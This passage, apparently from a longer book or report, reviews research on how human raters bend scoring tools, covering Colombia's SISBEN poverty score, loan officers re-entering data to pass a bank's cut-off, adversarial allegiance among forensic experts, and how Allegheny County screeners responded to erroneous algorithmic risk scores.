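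The original test also assumes that a score can take almost any value, whereas many forms produce only whole numbers. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) describes a simpler check, which compares the number of cases just on either side of the cut-off. If 200 families are within a point of it and each is equally likely to be on either side, about 100 should be on the favourable side, give or take 7. Finding 130 there would be very suspicious. But the check can mislead if honest scores become rapidly more or less common near the cut-off, since the two counts would then differ even without manipulation.

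Cerqueti and Ventura (2026), in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores*, think that counting the cases on each side of a cut-off is too crude for another reason, because the two sides can follow the same pattern even if their numbers differ. They instead divide each side into nine slices and check whether the slices match. They take the slice sizes from Benford's law, which fraud investigators also use and which describes how often each first digit occurs in many real-world numbers.

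As the simple model showed, none of these checks works well if raters push equal numbers of cases in opposite directions. In McCrary's example, a test decides which pupils must attend summer school. The teachers grading it fail some pupils who narrowly passed but would benefit from going, and pass an equal number who narrowly failed but would do better at home.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s Colombia decided to direct more of its social spending to the poor. To identify them, it created the SISBEN, a census of poorer neighbourhoods that gave each family a score from 0 for the poorest to 100 for the least poor. Urban families with a score of 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance. After 2002, the government used the score for many other programmes, such as housing improvements and food for elderly people.

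The central government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the computer program that calculated the scores. Municipalities chose when to hold the interviews and processed the answers themselves. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined how municipalities used this freedom under the first version of the SISBEN, which ran from 1994 to 2003. Their data included both the answers and the scores for about 18 million individual urban records, covering roughly 40 per cent of Colombia's population.

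One small false entry could be enough to move a family near the cut-off below it. According to the formula in Camacho and Conover's web appendix, a cement floor added 3.6967 points and a dirt floor added none. Suppose a family's true score was 49.5. Recording its cement floor as dirt would lower the score to 45.8. An official could instead enter the family's income per person as one fifth of the minimum wage rather than two fifths, lowering the score by 2.7 points to 46.8. A visitor could easily check the floor, but the income would be much harder to verify.

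From 1994 to 1997, the scores showed no detectable jump at 47. A large jump appeared in 1998, had nearly doubled by 2001, and was still there in 2003. Sometime after July 1997, the government had explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

Before that, some local politicians seem to have used the SISBEN differently. Many people believed that an interview alone entitled them to benefits, and the number of interviews rose sharply before mayoral elections, especially in 1997. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt. As people learned that they also needed a low score, the surges in interviews disappeared and the jump at 47 emerged.

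Officials therefore learned how to produce a qualifying score around the time voters began to ask for one. We can't tell from the timing alone how much each change mattered. Municipalities were already running the scoring program, so officials could presumably have worked out by trial and error which answers to change. Perhaps they didn't bother while an interview was enough to please a voter.

### Changed answers and copied answers

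An official who wanted a lower score could have overwritten the total or changed the answers behind it. To find out which, Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Their 2010 working paper reports that the housing and utilities parts of the score matched for more than 99 per cent of households, the education part for 97.5 per cent, and the demographic part for only 89 per cent. Most of the demographic mismatches came from the minimum wage, which local staff had to type into the program and could have entered wrongly by accident. The recalculated scores had the same jump at 47, so most of the manipulation must have been in the answers.

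The manipulation was cruder in a few places. Almost every SISBEN item carried a point value with four decimal places, so a family's total would almost never be a whole number. Yet four municipalities in one region recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced, all of them below 47. Several other municipalities recorded thousands of families with scores of exactly zero.

Changing answers separately for each family would take a lot of work, so Camacho and Conover suspected that some officials had found one set of answers that gave a low score and reused it. They looked for families in the same municipality and month whose scores matched on all four parts, and flagged the places and months where such matches were most common. This turned up about 415,000 people. Of these, 97 per cent scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national household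 survey, and 91 per cent were interviewed after 1997.

One municipality recorded interviews covering about 45,000 people on a single day, which would be about 13,000 household interviews at the census's average household size of 3.4. The people came from different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. All the records listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry worker.

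A density test at 47 would not have caught this batch, because 31 is far below the cut-off. The rater in the simple model stops at the cut-off because a bigger lie is harder for her, but copying a set of answers that scores 31 is no harder than copying one that scores 46. Camacho and Conover found the copied records only because they had the individual answers.

### Elections and innocent explanations

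If politicians were buying votes with low scores, they should have cheated most when they most needed votes. Camacho and Conover measured the jump in each municipality during the six months before a mayoral election and compared it with how close the previous election had been. They used the previous result because manipulation could have affected the current one. Jumps were larger where races had been closer. In the working paper, a winning margin about 18 percentage points narrower was associated with a jump roughly 15 per cent larger than average. The estimate is based on only 132 observations, and the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large.

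Camacho and Conover then repeated the comparison for two periods further from the election and found no clear link between the closeness of the race and the jump. This helps rule out worse record-keeping in places with close elections as the explanation, because it would presumably persist all year. Colombian mayors couldn't run for consecutive terms, but they could still help their party's next candidate or plan to run for another office.

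The researchers also considered several less sinister explanations for the jump:

- The formula itself might produce more scores just below 47 than just above it. There are about 16 billion possible combinations of answers, and Camacho and Conover calculated how many lead to each score. The counts rise and fall smoothly, with no jump at 47.
- Colombians might really have become poorer. The economy shrank by 4.2 per cent in 1999, but a recession should push scores down across the whole range, without creating a sudden drop at one number.
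- Officials might have interviewed richer areas first and poorer ones later. Within municipalities, however, the mix of neighbourhoods stayed fairly stable apart from the election surges. In one municipality with a sharp jump, the blocks that officials visited after 1998 had looked no poorer in the 1993 population census than the ones they visited earlier.

The best check came from independent household surveys. Camacho and Conover applied the SISBEN formula to surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose answers did not determine anyone's benefits. The 1993 survey had been a pilot for the SISBEN and asked almost identical questions. In all three surveys, the distribution of scores was smooth at 47. By 2003, the official scores were generally well below the survey scores, and their distribution had a jump at 47. The surveys were much smaller, with 9,000 to 20,000 urban households each, but a jump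 that large should still have been visible.

Camacho and Conover made a rough estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, which is around one in six of the urban records and seven times the number they flagged for repeated answers. Someone with access to many records probably produced the copied sheets, because no single family or interviewer could have done so. It is less clear who altered the rest. The working paper mentions stories of people who hid their possessions or borrowed children for the interview, and such a family's total would also match its answers.

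### A bank that kept every attempt

Researchers in Colombia had only the final answers. A major European bank kept a much rarer kind of record, which included every score its loan officers obtained before they settled on one. A similar record for the Pruitts would show both the honest 4 and the 5 that their caseworker saved.

In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) used almost 250,000 consumer loan applications from one bank. The bank based its decisions entirely on what economists call hard information, meaning verifiable facts such as income, debts and past repayments. This was supposed to keep the loan officer's personal judgement out of the decision.

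Their earlier working paper, *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), describes how the system worked. An officer entered the customer's details, and the computer returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). If the rating was worse than the cut-off, the computer rejected the application, and the officer could not override the rejection. But she could change the details and ask for a new rating. The bank's main systems kept only the last attempt, but a separate risk management system, which officers generally didn't know about, kept them all.

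Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25 per cent of their fixed salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. They also earned slightly more for customers with better ratings, but the average fee for making a loan was about 20 times the gain from improving a rating by one step. Officers therefore had a strong reason to raise an applicant's rating enough for approval, but little reason to raise it further. The bank also ranked its officers against one another at least once a week.

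The working paper follows one application for a €4,000 loan on the afternoon of 4 May 2009, when the cut-off was 11.

| Time | Monthly income entered | Debts entered | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Computer rejects |
| 4:14 | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | Computer rejects |
| 4:15:00 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passes, but officer rejects |
| 4:15:31 | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | Computer rejects |
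| 4:16 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Officer accepts |

The officer may have had second thoughts about the €10,000, because she replaced it with a figure closer to the original. When that failed, she went back to €10,000 within a minute. It's hard to believe she was correcting a typing mistake. The bank's ordinary records would have shown only the last row, which looks like any other loan that narrowly passed.

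### When the cut-off moved

The bank, worried about the financial crisis, tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 on 1 January 2009. It left the officers' sales targets unchanged, so they had to make the same number of loans from a smaller pool of acceptable customers. If officers were re-entering details to get past the cut-off, they should now have been trying hardest with customers whose first rating was 12, 13 or 14, because those customers would have passed the first time under the old rule.

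| First rating | Average attempts with cut-off at 14 | Average attempts with cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 11 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 13 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 14 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The extra attempts moved with the cut-off. Officers made more attempts for customers rated 12 to 14, who had just become unacceptable, and fewer for those rated 15 or 16, who were now further from passing. Typing mistakes are an unlikely explanation, because they would have had to increase for the first group just as the cut-off changed.

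Even after the change, though, officers made about 2.4 attempts on average for customers with the worst possible rating, 24, compared with about 1.5 for those with the best ratings. The simple model would predict no attempts to raise such a hopelessly low score. But another attempt took only a minute or so, and after a rejection an officer had an honest reason to check her entries for mistakes.

Only about 16 per cent of the applications that failed at the first attempt had a passing rating by the last. The ratings changed mainly in the financial part, which came from the income, costs, assets and debts that the officer typed in. The parts that came from an outside credit agency or from the customer's history with the bank barely changed.

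Berg and colleagues also ran McCrary's density test on the first ratings and found no jump. We should expect this if officers usually entered honest details first and changed them only after seeing a bad result. If the researchers had tested only the first ratings, they could have missed the manipulation.

### Corrections or lies

An officer who changes the debts recorded for a customer may have found a mistake or remembered that the customer had paid off a car. Berg and colleagues used later defaults to tell honest corrections from manipulation. If officers were correcting mistakes, their final ratings should be more accurate, and loans that took several rating attempts should default about as often as others with the same final rating. If officers were lying, those loans should default more often.

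Loans that had taken more than two attempts defaulted more often, but mainly when the customer's final rating was at the cut-off. In the working paper, when the cut-off was 14, customers rated exactly 14 defaulted within a year on 7.1 per cent of loans that had taken one or two attempts, and on 12.2 per cent of those that had taken more. After the cut-off moved to 11, the figures for customers rated exactly 11 were 7.8 and 10.1 per cent. The number of attempts made no significant difference for customers rated comfortably better than the cut-off, about whom an officer had little to gain from lying.

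Other patterns support this reading. Loans defaulted more often when officers had made their attempts in quick succession, with little time to check anything, and when they had reduced a customer's debts or costs. An officer would need a document to add income or assets, but she could reduce debts just by leaving one out. A customer's first rating also predicted default better than the change that followed it, which shouldn't have happened if the changes were corrections.

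The published version estimates that the manipulation lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points, which is €1.5 million less profit a year for every €100 million shareholders had invested. Manipulation was widespread among loan officers, so the bank couldn't have solved the problem by finding a few dishonest ones. Officers who were performing badly manipulated ratings more towards the end of the year, presumably because they were running out of time to meet their targets.

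Some banks require a credit officer to approve a loan officer's ratings. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, studied small-business loans under this arrangement and found that the control itself led loan officers to propose inflated ratings. The credit officers expected the inflation and reversed part of it. An honest loan officer might do badly as a result, because a reviewer used to inflated ratings may mark down an accurate one as well.

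### From a pile of scores to a single file

Even a very clear jump is poor evidence against any particular rater. Suppose the scores around a cut-off suggest that 40 families should score exactly at it, but the agency finds 60. Raters probably moved about 20 families there, but the other 40 belong there. An investigator who picked one of the 60 files at random would have only about a one in three chance of picking an altered one. She would need other evidence from the file, such as a contradictory note or an earlier draft.

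Most caseworkers don't handle enough families for her to test each one separately. Suppose a caseworker assesses 40 families a year and only four have scores close to the cut-off. If honest scores were equally likely to fall on either side, all four would land on the same side in one year out of eight. An agency that treated this as proof of cheating would accuse a lot of honest people. The bank had a complete log for each officer, but most agencies keep only the final version of a form.

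A jump is also weak evidence of motive. A Colombian interviewer who pitied a family with a sick child and a mayor who wanted its vote could both have recorded its cement floor as dirt, producing the same score. The link with close elections makes political motives more likely for Colombia as a whole, but it doesn't show why somebody changed a particular family's answers. At the bank, the pay scheme and the defaults make self-interest the best explanation for the overall pattern, but some officers may have believed that a rejected customer would repay.

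The density test may also miss bending when raters aren't aiming for a cut-off, for instance because every extra point brings money or a caseworker marks a mother harshly on every item. To detect this, a researcher needs to find out what the honest score would have been, for example by having several raters score the same case.

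## Controlled experiments on motivated scoring

A researcher who has only an agency's files must estimate what the honest scores would have been. She can avoid this in an experiment by giving many raters the same file and varying only their reasons for wanting a high or low score. Suppose 200 caseworkers score the Pruitts from identical notes, but some of them, chosen at random, first hear that any family scoring 5 or more will get a place on an excellent parenting programme. If those caseworkers give an average score of 4.9 and the others 4.3, hearing about the programme raised scores by about 0.6, allowing for chance differences between the groups. The researcher doesn't need to know the Pruitts' honest score to estimate this effect.

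Controlled experiments can show whether a motive is enough to change the scores that trained people give when they all have the same facts. Because the researcher chooses the motive and its strength, the results don't show how often officials bend scores at work.

### Experts hired by one side

Some US states can keep a sex offender confined after his sentence ends if a court decides that he is too dangerous to release. These trials often turn on psychologists hired by each side, who score the same man on the same tools. A 2008 study of real cases found that the state's experts reported much higher scores for psychopathy than the defence's experts did, according to Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012), in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*

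Lawyers might hire experts who already lean their way. Experts also select themselves to some extent. Neal (2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* and found that those more strongly opposed to the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases. Alternatively, experts might drift towards whichever side has hired them, an effect called adversarial allegiance. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that only a true experiment can separate the two explanations.

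Murrie, Boccaccini and two colleagues ran a controlled experiment for *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two tools if the participants came back later to score some files for $100 each. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 118 people from 15 states signed up and 108 returned three weeks after the training. A retired lawyer then spent 15 minutes with them, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence.

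He kept his remarks fairly mild. As a prosecutor, he said that the offenders his unit brought to trial were more likely than other sex offenders to reoffend. As a defence lawyer, he said that not every sex offender posed a high risk. In both roles, he hinted that there might be more work. Everyone then scored the same three files from real past cases, and some also scored a fourth. Four people guessed that the job was a deception, and the researchers discarded their data.

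One tool, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), measures psychopathic traits on a scale from 0 to 40. The other, the Static-99R, estimates how likely a man is to commit another sex offence, mostly from facts such as his age and criminal record.

| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum score | 40 | 12 |
| Cases with a clear difference between the sides | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Pairs of opposing experts in which the prosecution's scored much higher | 29% | 18–20% |

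In each of the three main cases, the prosecution's experts scored the man about three points higher on the PCL-R than the defence's experts. The man in the fourth case had very few psychopathic traits, which left less room to lower his score. The largest effect in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the side made no difference.

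The last row of the table pairs every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if they were facing each other in court. "Much higher" means a gap of more than twice the tool's usual measurement error, which is more than six points on the PCL-R. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent of pairs.

Comparing 29 per cent with 3 per cent overstates the effect of allegiance, because experts on the same side also disagreed a lot. In one case, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores from about 12 to 35, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013), a forensic psychologist's account of the experiment. If the scores on each side had a standard deviation of 4 points, the prosecution's expert would score more than six points higher in about 14 per cent of pairs even without any allegiance. A three-point shift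 due to allegiance would raise this to about 30 per cent. On these assumptions, allegiance roughly doubled the number of gaps that large.

Even a three-point difference can matter a great deal to the man being assessed, because 30 is the usual threshold for concern on the PCL-R. He might score 28 with one side's expert and 31 with the other's.

### Why the PCL-R moved more

A rater using the PCL-R has to decide, for example, whether a man is "glib" or "superficially charming". Each of its 20 items scores 0, 1 or 2, so an expert can add three points, without giving a false answer, by choosing the higher score on three doubtful items. Static-99R items cover facts such as the number of previous offences, which leave less to interpret. The same experts scored the same men on both tools, so differences between the raters or the cases can't explain why the PCL-R scores shifted more.

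However, Static-99R scores for one man ranged from 2 to 10. Presumably experts disagreed about how to apply the tool's rules to a messy criminal record, or made mistakes. An item that looks factual on the form can still require a judgement about which facts count.

The evidence in a case matters as well as the wording of the tool. *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, from Palo Alto University, summarises an experiment in which experts assessed police interviews with children. Despite its title, it reports that allegiance may be more likely when the evidence is *not* blatantly flawed. Experts on both sides can see when an officer has obviously put words into a child's mouth, but slightly leading questions leave each side's experts more room to read the interview their own way.

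### What the lawyer changed

Murrie and colleagues did not include a neutral group, so we can't tell whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's scored too low, or both.

It is also unclear why the lawyer's talk worked. The experts may have wanted to please him or to get more work, but he also told them about the men in the files. An expert who believed that prosecutors bring only the most dangerous offenders to trial might have read an ambiguous file more harshly without caring who won. The experiment is realistic in that an expert's employer in a real case supplies both money and a version of the facts, but it can't separate the effects of the two.

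Murrie and colleagues argue that allegiance is probably stronger in real cases. Experts may deal with a lawyer for weeks rather than 15 minutes, and they can interview the offender and choose whom else to ask. They can therefore steer the evidence before they score it, as the Pruitts' caseworker does when phoning around for someone who will mention drinking. But an expert who expects cross-examination may be more careful than one who only scores a file.

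The researchers also could not predict which experts were most susceptible from their experience, specialty or attitudes to sex offenders, and the effect was not due to a few extremely biased people. An agency that wanted to prevent this kind of bending by choosing better raters would therefore not know whom to choose.

### Loan officers paid by volume

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2012), Cole, Kanz and Klapper assigned pay schemes to loan officers at random, unlike the European bank that logged every rating attempt and paid its officers for volume. They recruited 206 loan officers from Indian banks, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge old applications for small-business loans. The researchers already knew which borrowers had repaid.

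Each session contained six applications: four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted, and one that the original lender had turned down, which counted as a bad loan. The officers didn't know this mix. Before each session, the researchers randomly assigned every officer a pay scheme:

- Under the baseline scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a good loan, nothing for approving a bad one, and 10 rupees for declining an application. Approving all six earned 80 rupees, and judging all six correctly earned 100.
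- Under the volume scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for every approval, good or bad. Approving all six earned 120 rupees, while approving only the four good ones earned 80.
- Under the high-powered scheme, an officer earned a reward for approving a good loan and paid a penalty for approving a bad one.

The officers typically earned about 125 rupees an hour in their normal jobs, so judging carefully under the volume scheme cost them about twenty minutes' pay per session.

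Officers also rated each applicant's personal, business, management and financial risk. Their pay did not depend on these ratings, and there was no minimum rating for approval. Yet they rated the same loans as safer when paid by volume, by up to 0.3 standard deviations, enough to make a loan of middling risk look safer than about 62 per cent of loans. Many officers took part in several sessions under different pay schemes, so Cole and colleagues could compare the same officer's ratings across schemes and account for some officers always being more generous.

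The officers inflated every part of the rating, including the borrower's character, which is hard to check, and the interest coverage ratio (a firm's earnings relative to the interest it owes), which is much easier to check. They inflated ratings for good and bad loans alike. A density test would probably miss this kind of inflation.

The ratings predicted default under every scheme, so the officers were still paying attention to risk. But volume pay made loans look safer while reducing the profit per loan by up to 5 per cent of the median loan size, so a bank that compared average ratings would have been misled. Delaying the officers' pay by three months weakened the harmful effects of volume pay, perhaps because they found later payment less tempting.

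Cole and colleagues suggest that wishful thinking led loan officers to inflate ratings that earned them nothing. In their account, an officer who wants to approve a loan doesn't like to think that it is a bad one, so she persuades herself that it is good. She might instead have inflated the rating knowingly, so that her paperwork would match her decision. Matt in State A made his form agree with his report, and loan officers may bring the same habit from work. The experiment doesn't rule out that second explanation, but its officers had much less reason to lie than those at the European bank.

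### Changing the criteria to fit the candidate

When no form fixes the weights, raters can get the result they want by changing which qualifications count most, without misdescribing anyone. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked people to assess a man or a woman for a job such as police chief. Some read about a streetwise candidate and others about a formally educated one. The evaluators redefined the job to require whatever credentials the man had, though they didn't describe the men and women as having different strengths.

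In a further experiment, evaluators committed to hiring criteria before they learned the candidate's gender, and the preference for men disappeared. This is close to the basic argument for scoring tools, which is that people can't tailor criteria to a favourite if they choose them before they know who will benefit.

The people who shifted their criteria most tended to consider themselves more objective. Uhlmann and Cohen reported in 2007 that prompting people to think of themselves as objective made them rely more on their sexist beliefs.

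These experiments were small, and their main results did not replicate. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020) combined materials from the first experiment in the 2005 paper and the third in the 2007 paper, and reran them with a much larger sample. Uhlmann was on the team, so this was not a hostile test. Male evaluators slightly favoured female candidates for police chief, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators had no consistent preference. On average, evaluators did not change their criteria according to the candidate's gender. Making men feel objective led them to rate women more favourably, the reverse of the earlier finding.

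Hardly anyone saw this coming. Of 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 expected male evaluators to discriminate against women.

Tierney and colleagues offer two main explanations. Some evaluators may sincerely have wanted to favour women, since those who strongly rejected sexist beliefs favoured them more. Others may have guessed the experiment's purpose and tried not to look sexist, since people who had taken part in similar studies also favoured women more. Such guessing could distort any experiment on biased scoring. Murrie and colleagues hired a fake client partly because experts who know that a researcher is testing their impartiality will try harder to appear impartial.

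The replication did not support the original claim that evaluators generally redefine a job to suit men. Evaluators who thought of themselves as highly objective did adjust the criteria, but in favour of women. So people may still fit the criteria to the candidate they prefer, though only some did so here, and an experimenter can't assume which candidate that will be.

The team didn't repeat the experiment in which people committed to criteria beforehand, so its result is neither confirmed nor refuted. But the result deserves less confidence than it had in 2005, because the experiment came from the same small set of studies and tested a way to remove a bias that later evaluators didn't show.

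### A newer test of committing beforehand

Better evidence for committing in advance comes from a study of a different subject. In *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, Ebersole (2019) asked people to predict how well they would do on a hard anagram task. Some recorded their prediction before the task, and others reported it afterwards. The predictions reported afterwards were closer to people's actual results, presumably because people had adjusted them, knowingly or not, much as a caseworker might adjust a checklist answer after seeing the total score.

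In the last of his experiments, parents and people who expected to become parents read about studies comparing day care with care at home. The studies used different methods and reached different conclusions. People generally thought better of the method that supported what they already believed. But when they had to say which method was more valid before seeing the results, their beliefs no longer predicted how they judged the studies, and they changed their minds more in response to the evidence.

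Tierney and colleagues reanalysed these data to find out whether people were defending what they believed or what they wanted to be true. The most informative cases were people who thought home care was better for children but used day care or planned to. If they were defending what they wanted to be true, they would prefer the study that favoured day care. They instead preferred evidence for home care, in line with their beliefs. A smaller 2011 experiment, co-authored by Uhlmann, had found the opposite.

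This makes the wishful-thinking explanation of the Indian loan ratings less certain. It also suggests that even if an agency removed every reward for a high score, raters who had already made up their minds about a family might still bend the scores.

A scoring tool commits a rater to the items and their weights but leaves the meaning of the items open. An agency could require the caseworker to define "does not cooperate" before her first visit, for example as missing two appointments without an explanation. Mrs Pruitt missed one, so the answer would be no, and the caseworker would have to break her own rule to get a fifth point.

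This remedy could work less well with experienced raters. William in State A knew before meeting a parent which reading of the drug item would help them, whereas Ebersole's participants had to choose a method without knowing whom it would favour. State A's written definitions also did not stop caseworkers like Matt. The child care experiment did not test officials or forms, so it supports trying this remedy out more than adopting it everywhere.

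### Structured methods that didn't help

Another possible remedy is to make raters work through the evidence more systematically. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) tried this with 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany. Each participant learned that they were working for the defence, the victim's side or the court, and then read a summary of a child sexual abuse case. Half then used a method designed for intelligence analysts. They listed the possible explanations for the child's statement, put them in a table against each piece of evidence, and looked for the explanation with the least evidence against it.

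The participants' final ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between the three groups, but their use of the evidence did. Those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those working for the victim's side. The table made no significant difference to either result.

This is a fairly weak test. The final ratings showed no allegiance, so the method could only show a benefit in how participants used the evidence. The control group followed the standard German approach, which already requires experts to consider other explanations and try to rule them out. The researchers had also hoped for at least 206 participants but had trouble finding enough people who knew the field, so they could easily have missed a small benefit.

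Earlier attempts to reduce allegiance were no more encouraging. Otzipka and Volbert describe experiments by Sauerland and colleagues in which neither telling people to consider both sides nor giving them alternative scenarios worked. Arbiyah and colleagues introduced the alternative before people read the file and found a very small effect, and only after combining two experiments.

Structure may fail here because the rater still fills in the table. An expert who leans towards the defence can mark an ambiguous remark as inconsistent with abuse, just as a caseworker can tick an ambiguous item. Committing beforehand works differently because people choose a standard before they know the result, whereas the people filling in the table already knew which side they were on.

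### Do raters know that they are bending the tool?

Most of the experts in the allegiance experiment seem to have been unaware of the bias toward the side that retained them. Murrie and colleagues later sent them their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this bias. Public-sector experts named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. Murrie says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that the experts' biases left them "less objective than they thought".

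The experts' denials are weak evidence of innocence, because an expert who had deliberately shaded her scores would deny it too. But the experts had met the lawyer for only 15 minutes and had been offered only a hint of future work, so it is hard to believe that a large share of them knowingly falsified their assessments.

By contrast, the officer at the European bank who kept changing one customer's debt figures until the loan passed almost certainly knew what she was doing. Matt is harder to classify, because he changed answers on purpose but thought he was correcting them. A rater can therefore bend a tool deliberately without believing it is dishonest.

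Researchers could separate deliberate inflation from sincere bias more directly by paying for accuracy. Suppose they offered each expert $200 for every score within two points of a neutral panel's average. An expert who was knowingly adding three points would have a good reason to stop. One who sincerely saw a glib and charming man would keep scoring the same way, because she would expect her score to win the money. Murrie and colleagues paid a flat fee per file, and Cole and colleagues paid nothing for accurate ratings, so neither experiment included this test.

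Whether raters bend forms knowingly matters because a penalty for lying deters only deliberate bending. Suppose raters bend 100 forms a year, 40 of them knowingly, and a new threat of dismissal prevents three quarters of the deliberate cases. That leaves 70 bent forms. If the raters had bent 90 knowingly, the same threat would leave about 32. An agency that assumed all bending was fraud might see the 70 remaining forms, conclude that its penalty was too light, and raise it again with little effect.

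Harsher penalties could also make things worse for honest raters. A caseworker who fears an accusation may avoid any answer she can't document, and so leave a real danger she sensed on a visit off the form. Someone like Matt might write notes that better justify his answers, which would make the answers harder to question but no more accurate.

An agency also cannot rely on raters to correct themselves. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes surveys in which forensic evaluators saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves and named willpower and introspection as possible remedies. Willpower might help someone who feels tempted to cheat, but an expert who has sincerely misread a file will find no such temptation when she examines her motives, and will trust her score even more.

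Remedies that don't depend on the rater's intentions are more likely to work against both deliberate and unconscious bending of scores. If a second person scores the file without knowing which side ordered it or what the first rater wanted, comparing the two scores can expose a three-point difference. The agency can then correct the score without having to prove that anyone cheated.

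## Whether departing from the score helps or harms

Correcting a manipulated score helps a family only if the corrected score leads to a better decision. Scoring tools are often wrong, so a caseworker who departs from one may be preventing a mistake or making one. Researchers have to look at what happened to people afterwards to find out which. They have done this mainly for tools that calculate a score from government records and leave the official free to disagree with it.

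### How good a departure has to be

The best argument for departing from a score is that the rater may know something decisive that the tool leaves out. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, describe a family in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose high risk score seemed to come mainly from the father's records. The hotline worker knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Nothing else suggested immediate danger, so staff overrode the score. Following it would probably have led to a pointless investigation.

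The best argument against departing from the score is that raters can't easily tell their prejudices from their knowledge. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where a tool recommended the same treatment for Black and white defendants at the same risk level. Judges overrode it more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones, and racial disparities grew. Even unbiased departures can make decisions inconsistent again. The Minnesota workers who didn't agree unanimously on any of ten cases would presumably also disagree about when to override a tool.

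Departures from the score improve decisions only if more than half of them are right. Suppose a tool makes the right decision for 70 of 100 families, and a caseworker reverses 20 of its decisions. If she picks those 20 at random, she will on average spoil 14 right decisions and fix six wrong ones, leaving 62 right. Because the tool is wrong about only 30 per cent of families, she must be much better than chance at spotting its errors to improve on it.

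An official who departs from the score can be wrong more often than the score and still do less harm, if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If missing a child in danger is three times as bad as making an unnecessary visit, a visit is worthwhile whenever the chance that the child is in danger is above one in four.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Much of the evidence comes from Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Staff on its child protection hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. This predictive risk model calculates a score from existing government records, so staff have no form to fill in.

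*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how the first version worked. A screener took a call, gathered information about the family and ran the tool. One statistical model estimated each child's chance of entering foster care within two years if the agency investigated. Another estimated the chance of a new report within two years if it didn't. Each model turned its estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest score for any child in the family. She made a recommendation, and a supervisor made the final decision.

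A score of 15 or more counted as high. The tool flagged a case for "mandatory" investigation if a child scored at least 18 on the foster care model, though a supervisor could override the flag. Screeners used the scores mainly for reports of neglect, because state law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse.

The foster care model predicts what officials and courts will do, which is not quite the same as what will happen to the child. A family may score high because it resembles families that lost their children in the past, whether or not those removals were justified. When researchers call this tool accurate, they usually mean its scores match the agency's later decisions.

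### Screeners who saw the wrong score

For more than two years, a fault in the system made some of these scores wrong. Database searches sometimes returned zero instead of the true number, so a family with several earlier reports could look as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores screeners saw up to December 2017 with the scores they should have seen. Most matched or nearly matched. The others provided a rare natural experiment, since researchers could not ethically show screeners wrong scores on purpose.

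The tool did influence screeners. The county investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after it began using the tool, but among families that should have had a mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Screeners did not follow the tool blindly, however. The county investigated only 66 per cent of the cases flagged as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, it investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low, and about 30 per cent of the others. The investigators' later decisions seemed to support the screeners. Of the families they visited in this range, the agency offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low, and to 15 per cent of the others.

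Screeners were much worse at noticing scores that were too high. They clearly corrected for these only at the top of the scale, and even there most families flagged by mistake were investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which Maryland judges showed the opposite pattern. When human error had distorted the recommended sentence for a violent offence, judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient and discount those that were too harsh. Having a person check a score may therefore remove errors in one direction but not the other.

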